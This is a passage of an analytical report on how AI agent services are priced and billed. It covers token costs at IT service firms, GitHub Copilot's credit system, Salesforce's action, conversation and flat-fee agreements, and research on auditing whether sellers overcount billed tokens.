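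On the TCS call, an analyst said that many clients were spending more on tokens than they had budgeted. Krithivasan replied that companies would use several models, including older or smaller ones for some work, and would need help to spend their money well. He didn't say how TCS and its clients divide the bill. In *AI Agent बढ़ेंगे, लेकिन खर्च कैसे घटेगा?*, a Hindi-language report published a few days later, Bajpai (2026) also writes that TCS described rising token costs as a major challenge for clients. Both TCS and Infosys sell help with choosing models, so they have a reason to emphasise the problem.

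One of Tech Mahindra's telecoms clients bought cloud services through the company as part of a larger deal. After a bigger technology company took over the client, it began to buy the services directly, and Tech Mahindra lost the revenue. A provider that resells tokens could lose revenue in the same way, even if its engineers had just as much work to do.

Accenture has changed which of its budgets covers tokens. *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) describes an internal announcement of new rules from 1 October. Accenture now pays for $29 of Claude use per person each month from central funds, and many employees have to charge anything above that to a project or team. Some had been using $500 to $1,000 a month. Some employees were also trying to get a Premium plan, which includes $250 of tokens a week (about $1,080 a month), so that their projects wouldn't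 have to pay.

The $29 cap therefore applies to what Accenture pays centrally, and people can spend more if a project will cover it. The company has about 799,000 employees (Stan, 2026, *Accenture caps staff Claude spending at $29 a month*). If all of them had a licence and used the full $29, the cost would be about $23 million a month, compared with about $400 million at $500 each. Far fewer people probably have a licence, but the difference explains why a company of that size would want use to be justified project by project.

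The client doesn't necessarily pay for tokens charged to a project. If the contract allows expenses, Accenture may be able to add the tokens to the invoice, but under an all-inclusive fixed price their cost comes out of the project's margin. One employee was building a tool for several clients at once, so someone would also have to divide the cost among them. Cox's account relies on the announcement and on employees' messages. In its statement to Cox, Accenture said that it makes AI available to all its people and provides "the right tool for the right work", but didn't mention the limit.

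### Token costs compared with labour savings

No provider discussed here has reported a loss or gain from token costs. Infosys gave the most detailed breakdown of its margin, which rose by 0.2 percentage points to 21.1% between April and June. A weaker rupee added 0.7 points, while spending on AI sales and marketing took away 0.5 and a cancelled client programme took away 0.4. Infosys did not list token costs, but they could be among the "various other expenses" that reduced the margin by 0.2 points, or about $10 million.

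That puts a rough limit on any sudden increase. If Infosys had started paying for $500 of tokens a month for each of those 80,000 employees, it would have spent $120 million in the quarter, or 2.4% of revenue. Its clients may be paying for the tokens, its staff may be using far less than that, or the previous quarter's figures may already have included the cost. TCS attributed 1.7 percentage points of its margin decline to pay rises, and Tech Mahindra attributed its higher margin to growth and a savings programme.

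The next quarter looked much the same. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*, reports these results for July to September:

| Company | Operating margin | Change from previous quarter | Revenue growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 24% | None | 2.8% |
| Infosys | 21% | None | 1.5% |
| HCLTech | 18.2% | +1.31 points | 2.6% |
| Wipro | 16.5% | +0.5 points | 0.6% |
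| Tech Mahindra | 14.8% | +0.4 points | 7.2% |

Most of these companies have had slow growth but stable margins. This could be because clients are paying less for labour, although the companies also blamed cautious clients and a weak economy. Stable margins don't show that token costs are small, because a provider can offset a rising token bill by employing fewer people.

Coforge, a smaller provider, says that AI has raised its margins. Its operating margin rose by 4.14 percentage points and its revenue in rupees by 49% (Dina, 2026, *Coforge says AI lifted margins. Rivals see 'AI deflation'*). But Coforge had also completed a $2.35 billion acquisition and didn't say how much it would have grown without the deal. The acquired business may already have had higher margins, so the results don't show how much AI contributed.

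Infosys's figures can give a rough idea of how token costs compare with labour savings. With about 300,000 employees, it earns roughly $5,650 per employee each month and spends $4,450. Suppose a provider with those averages replaces five engineers with three who use agents, and each of the three uses $1,000 of tokens a month, the top of the range that Cox reports from Accenture:

| Per month | Five engineers | Three engineers, same fee | Three engineers, fee cut by 30% |
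|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | $28,250 | $28,250 | $19,775 |
| Staff and overheads | $22,250 | $13,350 | $13,350 |
| Tokens | – | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Margin | $6,000 | $11,900 | $3,425 |

The labour saving is $8,900, about three times the token bill. That saving is probably a little too high, since some overheads don't fall when staff leave. Most engineers use far fewer tokens than this. Jellyfish found that a typical user's tokens cost $81 a month, which would be $243 a month for the three engineers.

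Token costs matter much more once the client has negotiated the lower fee. If the client also pays for the tokens, the provider earns $6,425 a month, slightly more than it did with five engineers. If the provider pays, its margin is 43% lower than before. If token use then doubles at the same price, the provider has $425 a month left.

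## Charging by use: tokens, credits and actions

A provider can avoid that squeeze by charging for what its agents use instead of agreeing a fee in advance. How much risk this moves to the buyer depends on the billing unit. A buyer who pays per token carries nearly all of it. If the charge is per action, such as looking up an order, the provider still has to cover the tokens each action takes. Credits can work either way, because the provider decides what a credit buys.

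| Billing unit | What the provider counts | Who sets the rate | Who pays if token prices rise | Who pays if a task takes more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token at list price | Tokens of each kind | Model developer | Buyer | Buyer |
| Credit worth a fixed sum (GitHub Copilot) | Tokens, converted into credits | Provider, following list prices | Buyer | Buyer |
| Action (Salesforce) | Steps such as updating a record | Provider | Provider, until it changes the rate | Buyer for extra actions, provider for longer ones |
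| Conversation (Salesforce) | Whole conversations | Provider | Provider, until it changes the rate | Provider |

### Tokens at list price

Under a pass-through, the buyer pays the token bill itself, and the provider adds a fee for everything else. The three-year example shows what this does to the price. In the first year of that contract, a task costs $0.25 in tokens and $0.10 in other costs, and the buyer pays $0.50. If the buyer instead paid for the tokens plus a fee of $0.25 a task, it would still pay $0.50 in the first year, but after that the price would follow the token bill:

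| Scenario | Price per task, years 1 to 3 | Buyer's total for 3 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | $0.50, $0.50, $0.50 | $1,500,000 |
| A. Token prices halve each year, token use stays the same | $0.50, $0.375, $0.3125 | $1,187,500 |
| B. Token prices halve each year, tokens per task triple | $0.50, $0.625, $0.8125 | $1,937,500 |
| C. Token prices double once, tokens per task rise 50% each year | $0.50, $1.00, $1.375 | $2,875,000 |

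The provider earns $450,000 in all three scenarios, whereas under the fixed price its result ranged from a profit of $762,500 to a loss of $925,000. The buyer now bears the uncertainty. In scenario C it pays $1.375 a task in the third year, almost three times the fixed price. In scenario A it saves $312,500, the extra profit the provider would have made under the fixed price.

The provider's margin also depends on the form of the fee. If the provider charged a percentage on top of the tokens instead of a fixed $0.25, it would need a markup of 100% to collect the same $0.50 a task in the first year. By the third year of scenario C, it would charge $2.25 a task and earn $1.025, nearly seven times its original margin. In scenario A, it would charge $0.125 and lose almost $0.04. The provider therefore earns more from a larger token bill under a percentage markup, but the same amount under a fixed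 fee.

### GitHub Copilot's move to credits

GitHub, the software platform owned by Microsoft, used to charge for its Copilot coding assistant by the request. Each interaction with a model used up one "premium request", multiplied by a factor that depended on the model. When it announced the change, GitHub (2026) explained that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same, and that it had absorbed much of the growing cost. In the worked example of how input builds up, a run of a hundred rounds cost about 35 times as much as one of four rounds. Under per-request pricing, both runs would have the same price, even with a multiplier for the model, because they use the same model.

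On 1 June 2026 GitHub replaced requests with credits on all its plans, except annual subscriptions that were still running. Foley (2026), in *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June*, dates the announcement to 27 April, so customers had five weeks to prepare. GitHub planned to show them a preview in May of what their usage would cost under the new system.

GitHub multiplies the input, output and cached tokens by the model's published prices, then converts the total into credits worth one cent each, according to its *Usage-based billing for individuals*. The forty-round example, which uses $1.13 of tokens at Gemini 4 Argon's current prices, would take 113 credits. The $10 Pro plan includes 1,500 credits a month, enough for 13 such runs or three runs of a hundred rounds, at 397 credits each.

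Copilot's credits are therefore a different unit, but they leave the customer with the same risk as a pass-through. A credit buys more tokens if a model's published price falls, but the customer uses more credits if the next model needs more tokens for the same job. Other providers' credits work differently. A credit from eesel, for example, covers a whole customer ticket, so eesel bears the extra cost of a long one. A buyer comparing two offers in credits has to find out whether each credit represents a sum of money or a piece of work.

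Copilot customers on paid plans get 10% off model costs if they let Copilot choose the model. Whether this lowers their bill depends on which model Copilot chooses, since one model can easily cost twice as much per task as another.

Companies on Copilot's business plans can pool their credits, which is worth a lot because use is so uneven. For example, 100 employees on the $19 Business plan each get $19 of credits a month, or $1,900 in total. If they use exactly that much and the heaviest third account for 79% of it, as they did among the JetBrains engineers, that third uses about $1,501 against allowances of $633. The company pays nothing extra if it pools the credits. Otherwise, it would pay at least $868 for extra usage while the same amount of credits went unused.

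Administrators can set budgets for the whole company, a cost centre or a single user. Once the credit pool is empty, they can pay for more at the published rates or stop. Under the old scheme, users who had run out of requests could carry on with a cheaper model, but GitHub removed that option. Under a hard cap, work that uses credits now stops until the next month or until somebody raises the budget.

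Copilot's code review uses both credits and minutes on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs. It uses the minutes because the review agent runs on GitHub's computers and gathers context from the wider codebase. To predict a review's cost, a company has to estimate both the tokens and the minutes.

Existing business customers didn't see the full effect in their first bills because GitHub gave them extra credits through August. On the Business plan, each user received $30 of credits a month instead of $19. A company with 100 users on that plan that consumed $3,000 of credits every month would have paid $1,900 in August and $3,000 in September, a 58% increase with no change in usage or published prices.

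### What users reported

Many individual users complained as soon as the change took effect. Ars Technica's *AI costs how much?* (2026) reports that some had used up a month's credits in less than a day, and Tom's Hardware's *Github Copilot customers report up to 100-fold price hikes* collects similar accounts from forums and social media. These are users' own figures, and people with very high bills are more likely to post about them. Neither outlet measured how a typical customer's bill changed.

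Large increases are plausible for people who mostly ran long agent sessions, because the price per request had undercharged for them. Someone who asked a cheap model short questions might have paid no more than before. Tom's Hardware adds that users find it very hard to estimate how many credits a long conversation or a question about a large project will use.

By then, GitHub had already increased the credits included in its plans. In April it had promised monthly credits equal to the subscription price, but after customers objected, it added a "flex allotment", which raised the total from $10 to $15 on Pro and from $39 to $70 on Pro+. GitHub guarantees only the original amount. The flex allotment can change with model prices and efficiency, so GitHub could later cut a Pro customer's credits by a third and still charge $10 a month.

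### The annual subscribers

Individuals who had paid for a year in advance could keep the request-based scheme until their plan ran out. But on 1 June GitHub raised the multipliers for most models. These are some of the changes that GitHub listed:

| Model | Requests used per interaction, before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | None |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 6 | 6 times |
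| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 9 | 9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 27 | 9 times |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.33 | 6 | 18 times |

A subscriber whose allowance covered 90 interactions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in May could have only ten in June, for the same annual fee. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which had used no premium requests, now used 1 and 0.33 per interaction, respectively. GitHub gave GPT-5.5 a promotional multiplier of 7.5 before the change and later replaced it with 57. Copilot's code review now takes 13 requests.

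Subscribers could not keep the old terms, but they could cancel and get a refund for the unused months, or put the remaining value towards a monthly plan. Those who stayed received no new models or features, and GitHub moves them to its free plan when the year ends. GitHub states in its documentation that multipliers are "subject to change", and the annual fee had never guaranteed a fixed amount of work.

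The same thing could happen in a multi-year business contract. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay one cent per credit for three years, and a typical task uses 50 credits. If the provider can raise that to 100, the buyer could pay $1 per task instead of 50 cents, even though the price per credit hasn't changed. A fixed credit price protects the buyer only if the contract also fixes the conversion rate.

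The advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group warned about this kind of arrangement on 26 August 2026, in *Agentic AI Contracts Expose Organizations to Runaway Costs With Limited Recourse*. Its guide, *Negotiate Safe AI Contracts to Prevent Bill Shock*, says that vendors define billable events, control how usage is measured and can change the pricing rules faster than buyers can renegotiate. The rules are often in documentation outside the contract, as Copilot's multipliers were. Info-Tech sells advice on such contracts, so it benefits when buyers worry about them, but the annual Copilot plans fit its description closely. The firm urges buyers to settle definitions, caps and audit rights before signing, because they lose bargaining power once their work depends on the agent.

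### Salesforce's conversations and actions

When the software company Salesforce launched its Agentforce agents in 2024, it charged $2 for each conversation, whether the customer asked for a shop's opening hours or needed help with a complicated machine. Salesforce later acknowledged that this pricing suited repetitive work but didn't scale well for customers who wanted agents to do many different things. *Salesforce Announces Flex Credit Pricing* (Kirkpatrick, 2025) reports that some organisations had balked at the price.

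In May 2025, Salesforce (2025) introduced Flex Credits as an alternative. It sold them in packs of 100,000 for $500 and charged 20 credits, or $0.10, per action. An action is a function the agent carries out on Salesforce's platform to get information or perform a task. In Salesforce's example, an agent explains the difference between two products and books a meeting with a salesperson. That takes three to six actions and costs 30 to 60 cents instead of $2. An exchange that needs no action is free.

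The two prices are equal at 20 actions:

**$2.00 per conversation ÷ $0.10 per action = 20 actions**

Paying by the action costs the buyer less until a conversation reaches 20 actions, after which paying by the conversation costs less. Salesforce kept both options, so buyers can pick the cheaper one for each kind of work. If they choose well, they will pay by the conversation mainly for long, complicated jobs, which also tend to use the most tokens. A provider that offers both options can't base its conversation price on the average cost of all conversations, because buyers will pay for the cheap ones by the action.

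Charging by the action splits the uncertainty about token use into two parts:

**tokens per task = actions per task × tokens per action**

The buyer pays when the agent takes more actions, and the provider pays when each action costs more to run. Kirkpatrick writes that the number of credits depends on how complex the action is, but Salesforce's price list set every action at 20 credits. A difficult action therefore cost the buyer no more than an easy one, unless the agent had to break it into several.

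The provider also bears changes in the token price. If an action took four rounds like those in the worked example, its tokens would have cost 5.6 cents on Gemini 4 Argon in November 2026 and 11.2 cents since Google doubled its prices in December. At $0.10 an action, the provider would have gone from making 4.4 cents after token costs to losing 1.2 cents. Salesforce doesn't publish what its actions cost to run, so its margin could be much larger.

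In the three-year example, a task that takes five actions would also start at $0.50. The price in the third year depends on why the agent uses more tokens. The lower figures in the table apply if it still takes five actions but uses more tokens on each, and the higher ones apply if it takes more actions of the same size.

| Scenario, year 3 | Tokens plus a $0.25 fee | $0.10 per action | Provider's cost per task |
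|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.31 | $0.50 | $0.16 |
| B | $0.81 | $0.50 to $4.50 | $0.66 |
| C | $1.38 | $0.50 to $1.13 | $1.23 |

In scenario C, the action price protects the buyer, but the provider loses money on every task. In scenario B, tokens cost a quarter of what they did in the first year, but the buyer still pays $0.10 an action. In the worst case, the agent takes 45 actions instead of five, and the buyer pays $4.50 for a task that costs the provider 66 cents. The buyer would do better with a price per conversation, or with the right to renegotiate when tokens get cheaper.

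### Unpredictable bills

The most common complaint about usage-based prices is that buyers don't know what they will owe. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months, according to an analysis by the research firm Forrester cited in TechRepublic's *AI Agent Cloud Costs Are Making Enterprise Budgets Harder to Predict* (2026). Info-Tech cites a 2025 report that 56% of companies missed their AI cost forecasts by 11% to 25%, and that nearly 24% missed them by more than half. Those figures include spending on AI projects with no agents.

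Providers respond with alerts, dashboards and caps. A cap limits the bill but doesn't make the work cheaper. In the third year of scenario C, a buyer with a budget of $500,000 could pay for only about 364,000 of its million tasks at $1.375 each. With a steady flow of work, the money would run out in the fifth month. The buyer would then have to find more money or do the remaining tasks some other way, so a cap is most useful for work that can wait.

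Limits on a single run, which Copilot offers for agent sessions, can stop an agent stuck in a loop from spending a week's budget overnight. The buyer still pays for the tokens used before the limit and may get no usable result.

A buyer can also get a lower price by committing to a minimum amount of use. Salesforce offered a discount to customers that committed to a yearly minimum, and billed them for the whole amount even if they used less. With a 20% discount, the commitment saves money only if the customer uses more than 80% of what it has paid for. Since so many companies misjudge their AI costs, a large commitment can easily be more expensive than paying full price as they go. Salesforce introduced a flat licence per user for employees' use of agents, partly because customers found it hard to work out how many credits to buy.

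### Paying for failure and waste

Under a usage-based price, the buyer normally pays for failed runs too. If each run costs $0.50 and four in five succeed, a completed task costs $0.625. Info-Tech lists retries among the events that vendors now bill for. As a compromise, the buyer can pay for all the tokens but owe the provider's fee only on completed tasks. In the first year of the example, with $0.25 of tokens per run and a $0.25 fee, this lowers the cost of a completed task to about $0.56, and the provider loses its fee on each failed run.

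A pass-through also gives the provider little reason to use fewer tokens, because the buyer pays for them. The provider chooses the harness, the effort setting and often the model, and these choices can change the bill severalfold. It might not notice when one of them is wasteful.

Model developers and other companies that sell tokens have a similar incentive, since more reasoning means more output to bill. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) argues that such companies have a reason to choose strategically how much computing a model uses for an answer. The paper proposes a mechanism like procurement auctions in which suppliers compete on quality as well as price.

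Ordinary competition helps if buyers compare providers on cost per successful task. A provider that wastes tokens will look expensive on that measure, but it may look cheap on price per token or per action. A buyer can test competing providers on a sample of its own tasks before it signs. Once it has connected an agent to its systems and trained its staff, moving to a cheaper rival takes time and money.

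### Can the buyer check the count?

A buyer that pays by the token has to trust someone else's count, even when it can see all the text, because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Damascus", which a model might write as two tokens and a dishonest seller could report as four, doubling the charge for that word.

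Sellers could be required to disclose how likely the model was to choose each token, so that customers can challenge an improbable split. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the split with the most tokens that still looks plausible is then a problem with no known efficient solution. But a dishonest seller can overcharge without finding that split. In tests on 600 prompts, a simple method raised the bill for a small Llama model by up to 11.2%, and it cost less to run than it brought in.

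That result came from the setting that gave the model the most freedom in choosing its words. With two stricter settings, the overcharge fell to 1.8% and 0.28%. The method works best at the high levels of randomness that people use for creative writing, so sellers could probably overcharge less on most business agents. A seller that discloses nothing could overcharge by much more.

Competition can make the problem worse. A seller could advertise a price per token 20% below its rivals' and report 25% more tokens than it used. It would earn the same from each answer as an honest rival while attracting customers who compare list prices.

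Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character instead of by the token. They prove that if the price of an answer is the sum of the prices of its parts, only a price based on characters removes the incentive to misreport how the text splits into tokens. At four characters per token, $40 per million output tokens would become $10 per million characters. Customers could check the character count of the text they receive, but not of reasoning they never see. A new tokenizer couldn't raise the cost of the same text, the way Claude Sonnet 5's did. The seller's margin would vary between answers because some text takes more tokens per character, but the seller could set the price to keep the same average margin.

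*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, proposes giving the job to an independent auditor. The auditor sends the seller a series of prompts. For each answer, it estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that text, and subtracts this from the number reported. It keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises when the seller reports more than expected and falls when it reports less. If the score passes 20, the auditor flags the seller. This keeps the chance of flagging an honest seller below 5%, and in tests it caught dishonest ones within about 70 answers. However, the auditor needs access to the model's token probabilities. These are easy to get from an open-weight model, but for a proprietary one the developer would have to agree to share them or a regulator would have to require it.

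Hidden reasoning is harder to check because the customer pays for text it never receives. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives the example of a benchmark run with OpenAI's o3 model that cost $66,772, more than 60% of it for hidden reasoning. Overstating that reasoning by 30% would have added over $12,000. The paper estimates the reasoning's length from the question and the answer, but its method also relies on data from the seller. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Token Inflation* that no audit of this kind is reliable unless its evidence comes from a source the seller doesn't control.

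A seller can also report its tokens honestly but make its answers longer than they need to be. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) devised a test for such padding that needs no access to the model. The auditor sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with an instruction encouraging a longer answer. An ordinary service writes much more the second time, but one that already pads its answers has less room to lengthen them, so the difference is small. In laboratory tests on four open-weight models, the false-alarm rate averaged under 2%.

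Chen and colleagues then tested 15 third-party services that sell access to OpenAI's models, and flagged seven. They stress that this doesn't prove deliberate padding, and the results give further reason for caution. Six of the seven only just reached the threshold. The test flagged seven of the 11 services that offered newer models, but none of the four that offered the older GPT-4o mini. Newer models may respond differently to the extra instruction, whoever sells them, but that can't be the whole explanation because some services offering the same newer models passed.

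*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) provides clearer evidence of wrong bills. It compared what gateways charged for GPT-4o with what they should have charged. Most were close, but one was off by 7.6% and another by 62.8%. The second gateway's token counts were similar to the others', so to catch the error a buyer would also have had to multiply the tokens by the agreed price and compare the result with the bill.

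These irregularities occurred at intermediaries, so they don't show that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google overstate their counts. But a buyer of agent work usually deals with an intermediary too. If the buyer pays for tokens through its own account with the model developer, it no longer relies on the agent provider's count, but it still has to trust the developer's.

Buyers can check actions against an invoice more easily than tokens when the actions leave a trace, such as a changed customer record or a booked meeting. But they can't easily tell whether the agent needed to look up the same record four times, which would cost $0.40 at $0.10 an action.

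## Tiers, allowances and flat fees

Buyers who want to know their bill in advance can pay a fixed fee per month or year, either for an allowance of credits, tokens or tasks (a tiered plan) or for unlimited use (a flat fee). A provider that charges a fixed price per task bears the risk of changes in token prices and in the number of tokens per task. With a flat fee, it also bears the risk of changes in the number of tasks.

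### When the allowance runs out

In a tiered plan, the price of a task depends on how much of the allowance the buyer uses. The $299 plan from eesel covers 500 customer tickets at about 60 cents each, but a buyer with 250 tickets pays about $1.20 each. Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) requires customers to use their credits before the end date of the order and allows no rollover. A customer that buys 100,000 credits for $500 and has used 60% of them by then pays about 17 cents per action instead of 10.

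If the buyer needs more than its allowance, the provider can stop the agent until the next period, slow it down, move the work to a cheaper model or charge extra. Salesforce charges extra. According to its *Buying Models*, customers that have prepaid or committed to a minimum pay their contracted rate for any further use, so they keep their discount.

These rules matter because some people use far more than others. Suppose a buyer has 100 employees, of whom 90 cost the provider $10 each a month and ten cost $300 each. The total is $3,900 a month, an average of $39 per person, and the ten heaviest users account for 77% of it. The provider charges $50 per person, or $5,000 a month. The table shows what the provider would earn if each person's allowance covered $40 of use.

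| Rule for use above $40 per person | Provider's cost | Extra charges | Provider's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $3,900 | – | $1,100 |
| Agent stops | $1,300 | – | $3,700 |
| Agent slows down and does half the extra work | $2,600 | – | $2,400 |
| Extra work goes to a model that costs a fifth as much | $1,820 | – | $3,180 |
| Buyer pays the provider's cost for extra work | $3,900 | $2,600 | $3,700 |
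| Buyer pools its allowances, $4,000 in total | $3,900 | – | $1,100 |

A limit affects only ten people, but if the agent stops, those ten lose 87% of the work they wanted from it, and they may be the employees who benefit most. A provider that stops the agent at $40 could also charge about $17 per person and have the same 22% margin as it would charging $50 with no limit.

Pooling, which GitHub offers its business customers, lets light users' unused credits cover heavy users' extra use, which cancels the effect of the individual limits. A provider that allows pooling therefore has to set the allowance close to the average use it expects. At $30 per person, the pool for 100 people would be $3,000, and the buyer would owe another $900 for use beyond it.

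Over several years, each task may also come to take more tokens. A 45% increase, like the one at JetBrains after a new model came out, would raise the average cost without a limit from $39 to about $57, which is more than the fee. If the agent stopped at $40, the provider's total cost would rise only from $1,300 to $1,705, but the buyer would get less work for its money because $40 would cover fewer tasks. If the contract defined the allowance as a number of tasks instead, the provider would pay for the extra tokens.

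### Why light users leave

If half of the light users cancel, the provider has 55 users who cost $3,450, or about $63 each. At $50 per person, it loses $700 a month. It would have to charge about $80 to restore its 22% margin, which would give the remaining light users even more reason to cancel. If all the light users left, the average cost would be $300. Economists call this adverse selection, in which a price based on the average user attracts people who cost more than average. Light users could save a lot by switching to a rival that charged by use, which would need only about $13 a month from each of them for the same margin.

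In a business, the employer usually buys for everyone, so employees can't cancel individually. But the employer can decide who gets the flat plan. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists an add-on at $125 per user per month with unmetered use of agents by employees. It also lists a $5 licence that gives access to fewer kinds of record and draws on Flex Credits, at 10 cents for a standard action. The two cost the same at:

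**($125 − $5) ÷ $0.10 = 1,200 actions a month**

That is 60 actions per working day. In one of Salesforce's examples, 100 employees each handle three cases a day and together use $1,800 of credits a month. With the $5 licences, the company would pay $2,300, compared with $12,500 for the add-on. The add-on includes other AI and analytics tools, so some companies would buy it anyway. A company that only wanted the agents would buy it for its heaviest users and pay by usage for everyone else.

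Salesforce restricts one way of picking the cheaper price. A customer can't use both Flex Credits and the $2 price per conversation in the same "org" (a separate installation of the software). A customer that wanted to pay by the action for short conversations and by the conversation for long ones would need at least two orgs.

### Why many buyers prefer a known bill

Light users often stay on a flat rate even when it costs them more. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) studied 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Those who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit.

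*Paying Too Much and Being Happy About It* (Lambrecht and Skiera, 2006) found the same preference for flat rates among customers of an internet provider. Some customers wanted insurance against a high bill, some disliked feeling each use add to the bill, and some overestimated how much they would use. Customers who overpaid on a flat rate were not significantly more likely to leave, whereas those who overpaid on a pay-per-use plan were.

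A flat plan may therefore keep light users longer than expected, even though they overpay. But both studies are about consumers with small bills, and a company with a purchasing department and detailed usage records is more likely to notice that it is overpaying. Companies also have their own reasons to want a fixed bill. A manager who overspends has to ask for more money, and one who fears overspending may discourage staff from using the agent.

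Salesforce's experience suggests that many business buyers share this preference. Its strategy chief, Bill Patterson, said in ITPro's *Salesforce targets better data, simpler licensing to spur Agentforce adoption* that most companies would find it very complicated to work out how many tokens it takes to qualify a sales lead. Salesforce introduced unmetered licences in 2025 partly in response to this difficulty.

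### Salesforce's unlimited agreement

In October 2025, Salesforce introduced the Agentic Enterprise License Agreement (AELA), which covers a whole company for a flat fee over a fixed term. Salesforce says it gives unlimited access to the services it otherwise charges for by use, with no overage fees. Forrester's *AI Agents Become Economic Actors* reports that the term is two or three years and that the products include Agentforce, Data 360 (which combines a company's customer data) and MuleSoft (which connects its software).

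Salesforce accepts that it may lose money on some of these deals. According to Forrester, chief revenue officer Miguel Milano said at an investor conference that customers who used agents that heavily would be the company's happiest. TechRadar's *Salesforce says it's OK with losing money on AI agents* quotes his reasoning: "then I have another 20 years to monetize that customer".

The three-year example shows how large such a loss could be. Suppose the buyer pays a flat $500,000 a year, the price of a million tasks at $0.50 each. Extra tasks cost the buyer nothing, so it has a reason to use the agent even for a task that saves it 5 cents and costs the provider 35 cents. The last column assumes that the number of tasks doubles each year, reaching four million in the third.

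| Scenario | Provider's three-year result, 1 million tasks a year | Result if tasks double each year |
|---|---|---|
| A. Token prices halve each year, token use per task stays the same | $762,500 | $50,000 |
| B. Token prices halve each year, tokens per task triple | $12,500 | −$2,450,000 |
| C. Token prices double once, tokens per task rise 50% each year | −$925,000 | −$5,450,000 |

Even in scenario A, where each task becomes much cheaper, the growth in use takes up nearly all of the provider's profit.

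Few Salesforce customers seem to use agents this heavily yet. *5 Biggest Channel Takeaways From Salesforce Dreamforce 2026* (Millward, 2026) cites a September Morgan Stanley report in which Salesforce's partners said that only a high single-digit percentage of customers had scaled up Agentforce. Many AELA customers may therefore still cost little to serve, and Milano's willingness to lose money may not have been tested much.

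Salesforce can also limit adverse selection by negotiating each AELA. Because it measures customers' use under its other plans, it can ask for a higher price from a company that already uses agents heavily. This works less well with a new customer, which may know far more than Salesforce does about how much it will use agents.

### What "unlimited" covers

The public description of the AELA includes no mention of a cap on use, but a customer's actual terms depend on the signed agreement. When chief executive Marc Benioff introduced the AELA, he said Salesforce might have to write "highly custom agreements", ITPro reports. Limits may therefore differ between customers.

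Unlimited use covers only the listed products, so an Agentforce customer has no right to a new product that Salesforce launches later and sells separately. Under Salesforce's *SFDC Terms of Use* (2025), a general document for customers who buy through a reseller, buyers agree that their purchase doesn't depend on future features or on Salesforce's public comments about them. The document also makes the services subject to usage limits. It dates from June 2025, before the AELA, so an AELA customer would need to check whether its own agreement replaces that clause.

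The AELA's fee may also depend on how many employees use it. TechRadar calls the agreement "seat-based", but Salesforce's description doesn't mention seats. If the fee is based on seats, a buyer that hires more people would pay more, although its agents could still do any amount of work.

Other providers state more openly that a flat fee has limits. The Access Group, a British business software company, sells AI features under such fees. Its *Fair Use Policy* (2026) defines the range of use that the fees cover and what happens when a customer exceeds it. Under such a policy, the buyer can be sure of its bill only while the provider considers its use normal.

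### What happens at renewal

The AELA fixes the price only until the term ends. Licenseware's *What SAM Should Lock Before a Salesforce AELA Renewal* reports that Gartner analyst Hannah Decker expects these agreements to become contracts for a defined quantity at renewal. Decker advises customers to track their use during the term and to agree limits on price increases before signing. Licenseware sells software for managing licences, so it has an interest in making renewals look risky. Nobody can check the prediction until the first two-year agreements end in late 2027.

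If Decker is right, heavy use would put the buyer at a disadvantage. In scenario A, if tasks double each year, the buyer gets four million tasks in the third year for $500,000, or 12.5 cents each. A new contract for that quantity would cost about $929,000 a year if the provider wanted a 30% margin, and $2 million at the original price of 50 cents per task. In scenario B, a 30% margin would require a price of almost $3.8 million a year.

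The buyer could reduce its use before renewal, but that would be difficult if it had built its work around the agents. This dependence also makes Milano's 20 years plausible. Salesforce's executives have said that its AI could become up to ten times more valuable to customers, and that the company could then earn three or four times as much from them.

### The return to per-user prices

Salesforce launched Agentforce in 2024 with a price per conversation, then added Flex Credits, unmetered licences and the AELA in 2025. By the end of that year, Benioff described a return to per-user pricing because customers wanted to know what they would pay (TechRadar, *Salesforce says per-user pricing will be new AI norm*).

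If agents allow a customer to manage with fewer employees, a per-user fee brings in less money even as the agents do more work. The AELA may avoid this problem. A company that went from 100 service staff to 60 would pay $7,500 a month for the $125-per-user add-on instead of $12,500. Milano doubts that such cuts will happen often and expects most companies to employ more people. Morgan Stanley is less sure and warns that revenue from usage may not replace revenue from lost licences.

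On 3 September 2026, Salesforce introduced three new editions of its software that combine a fee per user with a yearly allowance of credits, according to Subscription Insider's *Salesforce Includes AI Credits in New $195 and $395 Editions* (2026). The table compares them with the earlier editions for sales teams, using the earlier editions' September 2025 prices.

| New edition | Monthly price per user | Earlier edition | Credits per year | Standard actions those credits cover |
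|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | $195 | Enterprise, $175 | 500,000 | 25,000 |
| Advanced | $395 | Unlimited, $350 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Max | $550 | Agentforce 1, $550 | 2,750,000 | 137,500 |

Core and Advanced cost 11% and 13% more than their predecessors, but they also include products such as the messaging service Slack. Salesforce said in its announcement that existing customers would keep their prices on the older editions.

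Salesforce gives the credits to the whole org, however many users it has, according to its *Sales Pricing*. A company with ten people on Core pays $23,400 a year and receives credits worth $2,500 at list price. A company with 1,000 people on Core pays $2.34 million and receives the same $2,500, which covers 25 actions per person per year. For a large customer, the allowance is enough for a trial at most, and Salesforce carries very little of the risk that its agents will cost more to run.

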